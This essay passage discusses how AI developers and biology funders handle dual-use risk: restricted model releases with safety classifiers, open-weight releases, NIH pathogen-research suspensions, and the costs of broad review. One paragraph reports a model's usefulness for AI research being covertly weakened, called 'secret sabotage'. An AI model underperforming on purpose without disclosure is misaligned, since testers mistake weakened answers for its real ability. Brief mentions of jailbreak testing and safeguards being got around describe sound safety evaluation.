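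OpenAI tried a gradual release in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two other researchers had released their own copy of the full model in August, so OpenAI had delayed public access to such a model by about six months.

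Anthropic had a more capable model and a more definite danger when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the company's restricted release. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. They would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software before attackers had a similar model.

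Anthropic also published only part of what it found. It described some flaws only after the software's maintainers had fixed them. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the full description. The hash reveals nothing useful about the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that description in April.

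Anthropic may have given up less by restricting the model than it appears. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone. He also expected other companies to release models with similar abilities within 6 to 18 months, and OpenAI was already preparing a limited release of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

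Models that anyone can download were not far behind either. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that the UK AI Security Institute had compared two recent ones with closed models, which people can use only through the developer. On narrow hacking tasks, they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025, and it was somewhat longer for attacks with many steps. If the four-to-seven-month gap held for Mythos Preview, the partners had until some time between August and November to fix the easier flaws. A large company can do a good deal of repair work in that time, but many organizations take longer just to install updates.

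### A general release with a weaker model behind it

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. When they detect one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, so they catch some harmless requests, but they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing's partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking restrictions.

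The biology restriction was especially broad, partly because of another skill that Anthropic had not explicitly trained. Its Mythos-class models were better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. That could help develop treatments, but a similar skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Anthropic no longer trusted a narrow block on questions about bioweapons, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 and planned to give selected researchers fuller access. It could restrict access to the skill without removing it from the models because every request went through its classifiers.

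Such a release is only as safe as the classifiers. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards across a class of harmful tasks, and found none. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks.

A hosted model can at least be switched off. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both new models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals but had no reliable way to identify them, so it suspended both models for everyone. Whether or not the order was justified, it stopped use of Fable 5 almost immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the controls on 30 June,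 and public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

Users need to know when a model is restricted, though. Anthropic had also limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research without making this clear, and researchers accused it of "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company dropped the covert policy within about a day of the launch. Hidden limits are a particular problem for safety work, because an outside tester could mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do.

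### Weights that anyone can download

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made a different choice with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It planned to publish the model's weights, so it first tried to make the model itself less dangerous. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training and then tested the model on real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that in the company's own test, a version trained with that material left in solved 90.5% of the tasks and the release version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

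Even after the cuts, the released model was far better at hacking than the one it replaced. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the 57.2 points that further training had added to K3's score.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) summarizes Moonshot's explanation of where the model's hacking skill came from. The skill grew steadily as the company increased the later stages of training, which included text and practice tasks about security. Maier says nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, but that description is generous because the training included security tasks. Most of the skill remained when Moonshot removed the security material and kept the general programming tasks. This fits the evidence from Mythos Preview that hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming ability. It isn't proof, because Moonshot's filter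 may have missed some security material, and K3.1 Pro also inherited what K3 had learned.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers do. It argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. It also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months, so its release would not extend what AI could already do in hacking. Outsiders can't check that claim because the test is private. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, by early November.

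Nobody can recall the weights now, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without contacting Moonshot. Deleting the company's own copy wouldn't affect the others. Moonshot can't see what people use those copies for, require those people to use a classifier, or add a safeguard to the copies later.

People can also train a downloaded model further. Researchers restored some of Evo 2's knowledge of human viruses this way with a modest amount of data, and somebody could try the same with Kimi and a collection of exploits. Removing material from the training data can therefore delay a determined person but probably won't stop them.

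In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controlling the data such a person would need. They would leave the vast majority of biological data open and sort the rest into four levels of increasing risk. To use the most sensitive data, approved researchers would send their programs to a secure computer system and receive only results that somebody had checked. The restrictions would lift for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

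This is close to the system the NSABB wanted in 2012, and health researchers use similar ones for patients' records. It suits newly created laboratory data, which start out in one place. It would do much less against hacking, because descriptions of software flaws and working exploits are already widely available online.

### Does a warning spread the danger?

Announcing that something dangerous is possible can help attackers even without instructions, because they learn which line of work is worth pursuing. The more surprising the announcement, the more it helps them. The H5N1 result settled an open question, so the fact most useful to health officials was also a strong hint to anyone else. Anthropic's announcement revealed less, because AI companies and criminals already knew that models could help with hacking, and several developers were working on similar models.

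A warning is also more useful when defenders can act on it quickly. A software company that learns of a flaw can often fix it within days or weeks. Flu vaccines take months to make, and the NSABB's minority doubted that surveillance would give even that much notice. Graham told Axios that the security industry needed to know what was coming, and by this reasoning he was probably right to speak. The argument is weaker for a pathogen that has no treatment yet.

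Keeping a danger quiet is also risky. If Anthropic had told only its partners, everyone else would have had less reason to hurry, and the news might have leaked anyway. A developer can often warn about a general ability while withholding the details, as the MegaSyn team did when it described its exercise without publishing its list of molecules. This stops working when others can reconstruct the details without much difficulty, as the WHO group thought they could for H5N1.

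### One publisher among many

Suppose ten laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each considers the question carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.1)¹⁰ ≈ 65%

All ten may be responsible and well-meaning, but the outcome depends on the one that is most optimistic about the benefits. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016.

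In a frequently cited example, a Canadian team made horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and published the work in 2018. One of the team's aims was to show that someone could recreate smallpox the same way. Critics replied that the team could have made the point more safely, and that many other scientists could have done the work but chose not to.

As a remedy, Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that each actor give weight to what the others would decide. If the ten laboratories voted and published only with a majority, the chance of a wrong decision would fall to about 1 in 7,000. That figure assumes that their mistakes are independent, but scientists with the same training and incentives often make the same mistakes. In the year-long H5N1 pause, 39 researchers did cooperate, so no laboratory fell behind a rival that had signed. This was possible because few groups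 did this research and they all knew one another.

Giving every laboratory a veto would create the opposite problem. If each had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless paper, the ten would block 65% of harmless papers. The one laboratory that wants to publish may also be right and the others too cautious, and a result that nobody publishes can't help anyone prepare.

AI developers have more reason to race than the flu researchers did, and some of them are in rival countries. Each can also argue, often truthfully, that holding back would change little. According to Moonshot, an open model from its competitor DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, above K3.1 Pro's 81%. Even if Moonshot had withheld Kimi's weights, anyone who could run DeepSeek's model would still have had access to that level of skill.

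Moonshot's rule of staying behind the best closed models is less cautious than it sounds, because the limit rises whenever those models improve. Anthropic relied on its classifiers and its ability to suspend access when it released Fable 5. If another developer takes that release as permission to publish the weights of a similarly capable model a few months later, people get similar capabilities without either protection. A capability limit agreed before anyone knows which company will reach it first would not rise each time a competitor released a stronger model.

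## What review costs, and the dispute over its breadth

Review takes up staff time, delays research and sometimes stops harmless work. Supporters of a broad trigger for review accept more of these burdens so that reviewers miss fewer dangers. The best-documented recent examples of these burdens come from the United States, where NIH suspended dozens of infectious-disease projects in the summer of 2025.

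### The projects suspended in 2025

Executive Order 14292 required agencies to suspend any research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function until a new policy was ready. NIH paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a July 2026 *Science* report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Treatment Action Group (2025), a health advocacy group, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among more than 40.

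Tuberculosis kills over a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists don't usually consider it a likely cause of a sudden, dangerous outbreak. NIH flagged 12 of the 22 awards under the part of the order about making a microbe resistant to treatment or harder to detect. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists antibiotics, survives treatment or evades the immune system, while others aimed to weaken it. The American Society for Microbiology complained to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations that some of the halted experiments had been standard practice, and safe, for more than 40 years (ASM, 2025).

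The government could fairly answer that a strain with new drug resistance isn't harmless and that someone should check such experiments, but NIH stopped the work before anyone had finished checking it. Staff at its infectious-disease institute had listed the projects that might fall under the order, then removed those they judged safe. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, made them submit the full list. He overrode the agency's experts on nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies, according to a Washington Post report that Treatment Action Group cites.

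NIH defended this in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It said the staff were supposed to identify projects that might qualify, but had "inappropriately" gone on to decide which ones did. It also said the pause would be temporary and the final decisions would come under the new policy.

That may be a correct reading of the order, but it meant that the staff's caution delayed a lot of research. The projects were apparently still paused in early December 2026, almost 17 months later. Forty projects paused for 17 months lose about 57 years of project time, although some teams could probably continue other parts of their work. The total could have been much larger, because Memoli had sent the White House a list of 172 more awards for possible suspension. NIH also stopped some antibody studies that did not use a pathogen directly,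 which puzzled the scientists *Science* spoke to.

### Hours, money and work that nobody proposes

No one seems to have published a survey of the hours that universities spend on dual-use review. COGR, an association of American research universities, has collected figures on other federal rules, which give a rough idea of scale. Ten institutions described the time and money needed to comply with research-security rules, which are meant to stop foreign governments from misappropriating research. Nine of them reported between about 100 and 3,500 hours of work before the rules took effect. All ten had moved existing staff onto the task, at a cost of roughly $75,000 to more than $250,000.

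In a 2022 survey on NIH's data-sharing rules, COGR projected that the rules would cost each mid-size or large institution more than $1 million a year, with about half falling on researchers and their departments. Universities have an interest in showing that rules are expensive, and the data-sharing rules are not much like dual-use review, in which only a few projects need a full assessment.

The July 2026 policy requires some work on every life-science proposal. For illustration, if agencies received 50,000 applications a year and each took an extra hour to evaluate and certify, the total would be 50,000 hours, or the work of about 25 full-time staff nationwide. That is a modest burden compared with 40 stalled projects, so how agencies treat flagged projects probably matters more than the paperwork for the rest.

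Research that scientists decide not to propose is the hardest loss to measure. Some scientists said in the 2007 survey that they had changed their work over fears of bioterrorism, and they may sometimes have been wise to do so. An investigator with doubts about a project today can declare them and wait, answer "no" and risk the penalties, or study something else. No agency records how many investigators switch to other work, or whether the experiments they gave up were dangerous.

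Some microbiologists expect the damage to build up over time. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined*, a response to the NSABB's 2023 proposals, predicts that unnecessary review would slow most American microbiology, make it more expensive and put young scientists off the field. The paper does not oppose oversight in general, and it welcomes the plan to merge two overlapping systems. Its prediction is plausible, but it comes from people whose own work would face the extra review.

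The evidence for the benefits is also thin. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, recommends that institutions screen their research, but classes the support for this as "consensus-based", meaning that authoritative guidance documents agree on it. Zhang gives a stronger label only to measures that observational or experimental studies also support, such as laboratory safety systems.

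### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous projects are rare, and this makes a broad screen expensive even when it is accurate. As an illustration, suppose that 10 of 10,000 projects are dangerous. A screen catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It finds nine dangerous projects, misses one and raises about 500 false alarms (5% of 9,990). The share of flags that are right is

9 ÷ (9 + 500) ≈ 1.8%

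About 98 of every 100 flagged files are harmless, so a reviewer may stop reading carefully long before reaching a dangerous one. If the screen wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless projects, there would be about 100 false alarms, and 8% of the flagged projects would be dangerous.

Adding a short expert reading between the screen and the full review changes the results. Suppose the screen takes 15 minutes per project, the expert reading four hours and the full review 40 hours. Suppose also that the expert sends 90% of the dangerous projects they read and 5% of the harmless ones to full review, and that the full review is always correct. The last row of the table uses a looser screen, which catches 99% of dangerous projects but also flags 20% of harmless ones.

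| Procedure | Dangerous projects found, on average | Full reviews | Full reviews that involve a dangerous project | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of everything | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 400,000 |
| Screen, then full review | 9 | 509 | 1.8% | 22,800 |
| Screen, expert reading, full review | 8.1 | 33 | 24% | 5,900 |
| Looser screen, expert reading, full review | 8.9 | 109 | 8% | 14,900 |

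The expert reading saves about three-quarters of the hours but misses almost one more dangerous project. Using some of the saved time for a looser screen makes up most of that difference. The procedure in the last row finds nearly as many dangerous projects as a screen followed directly by full review, in about two-thirds of the time.

The difference in delay is larger still. If all 509 flagged projects stopped for 90 days, the new national review body's target, they would lose about 125 years of project time. If experts cleared most within a week and only 33 waited the full 90 days, the loss would be about 18 years. Staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute were doing a similar expert review in 2025 until Memoli told them to send the full list.

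These numbers depend heavily on how common dangerous projects are, which nobody knows. If there were 100 among the 10,000, 15% of the projects flagged by the original screen would be dangerous, and the screen would seem much less wasteful. The calculation also assumes that an expert's mistakes are unrelated to the screen's. But a plan for a mouse contraceptive might pass a quick screen because it looks harmless and so never reach an expert, who might have thought it harmless too.

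### The argument of 2014

Scientists have argued about how broad review should be at least since the H5N1 papers. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that the officials who had funded those experiments thought them vital for pandemic preparation, while some scientists wondered whether the research could start a catastrophe. The two sides organized in July 2014, after a series of accidents with anthrax, bird flu and forgotten vials of smallpox at American government laboratories.

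Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, helped found the Cambridge Working Group, which wanted to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment. The assessment would include a comparison with safer ways of answering the same scientific questions. Scientists for Science replied that researchers could work on dangerous pathogens safely, and that the work was essential for preventing and treating disease but too unpredictable to assess accurately.

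The two sides' estimates of the risk were far apart. Later in 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of work on a virulent, transmissible flu virus in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 teams, objected that they had ignored his laboratory's precautions. He calculated that an infection there would occur and spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure, or once in 10,000 years, is more than three million times as high.

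When estimates differ this much, the decision depends largely on what happens by default. Under the Cambridge group's approach, the work would wait until somebody had shown it was worth the risk, while Scientists for Science would have let it continue under the existing safeguards. The unpredictability of research makes its benefits as hard to forecast as its accidents, so it doesn't settle which default is better.

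The White House's pause on funding for such experiments began that October and lasted until December 2017. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* quotes Francis Collins, then NIH's director, defending the value of such studies even as the government stopped paying for them. The pause delayed the research it covered for much longer than the 2025 suspension has so far, but it applied to three kinds of virus and did not cover tuberculosis research.

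### Arguments over the 2026 policy

The Cambridge group had wanted strict treatment of a narrow category, but the disputes of the 2020s have been more about how much research the rules should cover. In 2023 virologists warned that the NSABB's proposals would stop critical research, including vaccine work. The 2024 rules were narrower than those proposals, as the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted. Think Global Health's *Gain of Fiction* complained that the terms of the 2025 order were broad enough to stop a high school biology class.

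In its policy, the U.S. government argues for banning some research because the benefits clearly do not outweigh the risks, and says nobody should do it "in any circumstance". Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said in HHS's announcement that the government had a duty to protect Americans and should "not fund research that could put them at risk". NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funders would no longer be able to assess their own work.

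There is a good argument for the ban. One pandemic could outweigh the benefits of many successful projects, and reviewers who judge case by case have a long record of finding the benefits worth the risk. The ban was supposed to end this weighing, but reviewers still have to do it when they decide, case by case, which projects the ban covers. Under a footnote in the policy, they should weigh a project's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm.

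The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy "broadly defines several categories of research" and that shutting them down would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, argued for spending on facilities and training to make the work safer. But he saw the international rules as a step towards holding other countries to American standards.

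HHS responds that the policy preserves research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. The society has reason to doubt how well that will work, since much of the suspended tuberculosis research was meant to lead to new drugs and vaccines. But Segal's alternative of better laboratories and training is also incomplete, because it prevents accidents but does little about misuse, which was the main worry over mousepox.

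Some practitioners doubt there was much to fix. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, told Infection Control Today that existing safeguards already support safe science, and asked "what specific gap" another oversight committee would fill (*Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?*, 2026). GAO had identified such a gap in 2023, when it found that the health department couldn't be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. That finding is a reason for better detection but doesn't by itself justify a ban.

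Lipsitch's views are useful here because he has wanted stricter rules for more than a decade. He gave the 2024 policy an A minus and called it clearer than its predecessor, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He also cautiously supported the 2025 order, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. He had moved to Stanford by the time of the 2026 policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) quotes him as saying that its possible implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

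A cautious official could decide that any gain in drug resistance might have serious consequences for society and block routine tuberculosis work, while a lenient one could decide that a single experiment hardly ever has such consequences and approve almost everything. The government can reply that general wording lets reviewers catch dangers that a list would miss, and that guidance will make the wording more precise. The White House must approve every agency's implementation plan, which should make the plans more consistent, and must review the policy at least every four years. After Memoli's intervention in 2025, however, some scientists may find central control more worrying than reassuring.

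The harshest criticism came from Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, who thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. She also told *Science* that researchers can't always predict their results, and that the administration was in effect betting on no major outbreak during its term.

Her claim about intention is hard to prove, and officials say the opposite. Bhattacharya said that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research benefits society enormously. Her worry about the policy's effect doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Given the penalties for missing a dangerous result, some investigators will choose a safer subject. NIH could estimate how many by comparing the change in applications for pathogen research after the policy with the change in similar fields it doesn't affect. That would show how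 much research the policy deterred, if any, but not how much of that research was dangerous.

People who wanted a tougher policy were also unhappy. In September 2025, Reason reported that biosafety advocates feared the administration was retreating from its promise of real restrictions (Britschgi 2025). NIH has since gone further in one area, reviving a network that studies emerging diseases but banning it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's mission.

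### If all research is dual-use

Sam Weiss Evans, who studies how governments oversee science, thinks these arguments start from the wrong premise. His 2022 essay "When All Research Is Dual Use," in *Issues in Science and Technology*, opens with the MegaSyn case. He thinks the program's developers meant well but worked in a system that had classed only a small part of science as a security concern. Most oversight resources go to known dangers, so new ones are most likely to appear in research that nobody is monitoring.

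A label that applies to everything can't guide review, which is why the NSABB defined a narrower category. Evans partly avoids this problem because he isn't asking for every project to go to a committee. He thinks lists of pathogens are still essential, if very limited, and says that he is not inviting more regulation or reporting. He wants scientists to think about security from the design stage onwards, and suggests ways to encourage this:

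- Students could learn to consider misuse early. The iGEM competition already trains about 6,000 synthetic biology students a year to think about the social context of their projects.
- Funders could set up advisory groups while they are still planning a programme, as the US defence research agency DARPA has done.
- Grant panels could include people from security, ethics and the social sciences. The Joint Genome Institute, run by the US energy department, has tried this.

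Attention of this kind is less burdensome than formal review. If the teams behind 10,000 projects each spent two hours discussing misuse with an outsider, the total would be 20,000 hours, a little less than it takes to screen the same projects and fully review the 509 flagged ones. No project would have to stop. These conversations could also cover projects that a screen would not flag, including MegaSyn and perhaps the mouse contraceptive.

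The weakness of Evans's approach is that nobody has to act on the conversation. Evans offers examples of institutions trying it but no evidence that it has prevented harm, and a team that doesn't want to find a problem can easily get through the two hours without finding one. The approach seems best used alongside a narrow, compulsory review. Bhattacharya (2026) comes close to the same idea in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which urges scientists to think about the risks and benefits of every experiment, whether or not it meets a high-risk definition.

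### What broad review would cost in AI

A biologist can build a simple first screen from the names of organisms and a few kinds of experiment, but AI research has no equally good list of topics. A method that makes training more efficient may improve a model's medical advice, programming and hacking at once, and the paper describing it need not mention any of them. A search for words like "exploit" or "toxin" would miss that paper, while a search broad enough to catch it would flag much of the field. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. At the illustrative false-alarm rate of 5%, a screen would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

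Several scholars still favour adapting biology's system. In *Dual use concerns of generative AI and large language models* (2024), Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis propose redefining the criteria for dual-use research of concern to fit language models. In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (Research Ethics, 2025), Andreas Brenneis argues that precautions should begin early in the research because AI is so hard to govern. He recommends risk assessments, checklists and advance registration of studies, and wants ethics committees to review dual-use risks through a process designed for AI.

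Brenneis's approach, like Stanford's panel, relies on early review, which could easily miss a skill that appears only after training. The approach would therefore need a second check once the model exists.

Opponents of broad controls often argue that critics count a model's dangers without asking how much risk it adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues call this addition the "marginal risk" in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They compare a model with what people could already do using, for example, a search engine, and found that most earlier studies of misuse had not made this comparison properly. Their test would remove many false alarms, but a reviewer who applies it to one model at a time could approve a long series of small increases in risk, as with the 1918 flu research.

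Some biologists resent being treated differently from AI developers. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), a satire by a virologist, retells AI companies' security incidents as leaks from virology laboratories and imagines the public demanding outside oversight. The comparison is fair in one respect, since virologists with federal grants face more compulsory review than AI developers do. Rasmussen's claim that virologists "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks" is more doubtful. Many scientists thought some of their colleagues were taking such risks, which is why the Cambridge Working Group existed.

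Review would burden some organizations more than others. A developer with thousands of staff can employ a full-time testing team, so its main burden is the delay, during which a competitor may release something similar. A five-person company works roughly 10,000 hours a year. If preparing for a new rule took 3,500 hours, the top of COGR's range, it would use about a third of the company's working time. University groups can share an institution's costs, but most biosafety committees know little about machine learning, and a university with three AI researchers can't easily form an AI committee without asking them to review one another.

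Exempting small groups, as the American state laws largely do, avoids this burden but also exempts projects like MegaSyn. Universities could instead share a panel like Stanford's. Small groups often adapt models that somebody else has already tested, so a reviewer could concentrate on what the adaptation changed. Free tools would help with that, such as Inspect, the software the UK AI Security Institute releases and uses to run its own evaluations.

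AI developers can also make false alarms much less burdensome than NIH did. Suppose the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 intervened in 5% of sessions, the upper limit of Anthropic's figure, and one session in 100,000 was a serious attempt to cause harm. At most one intervention in 5,000 (0.02%) would then be correct, compared with 1.8% for the illustrative screen. But a user who is wrongly flagged usually still gets an answer, from a weaker model. The burden is greater for biologists whose whole job involves the blocked subject, and they need a quick way to prove who they are and get fuller access.
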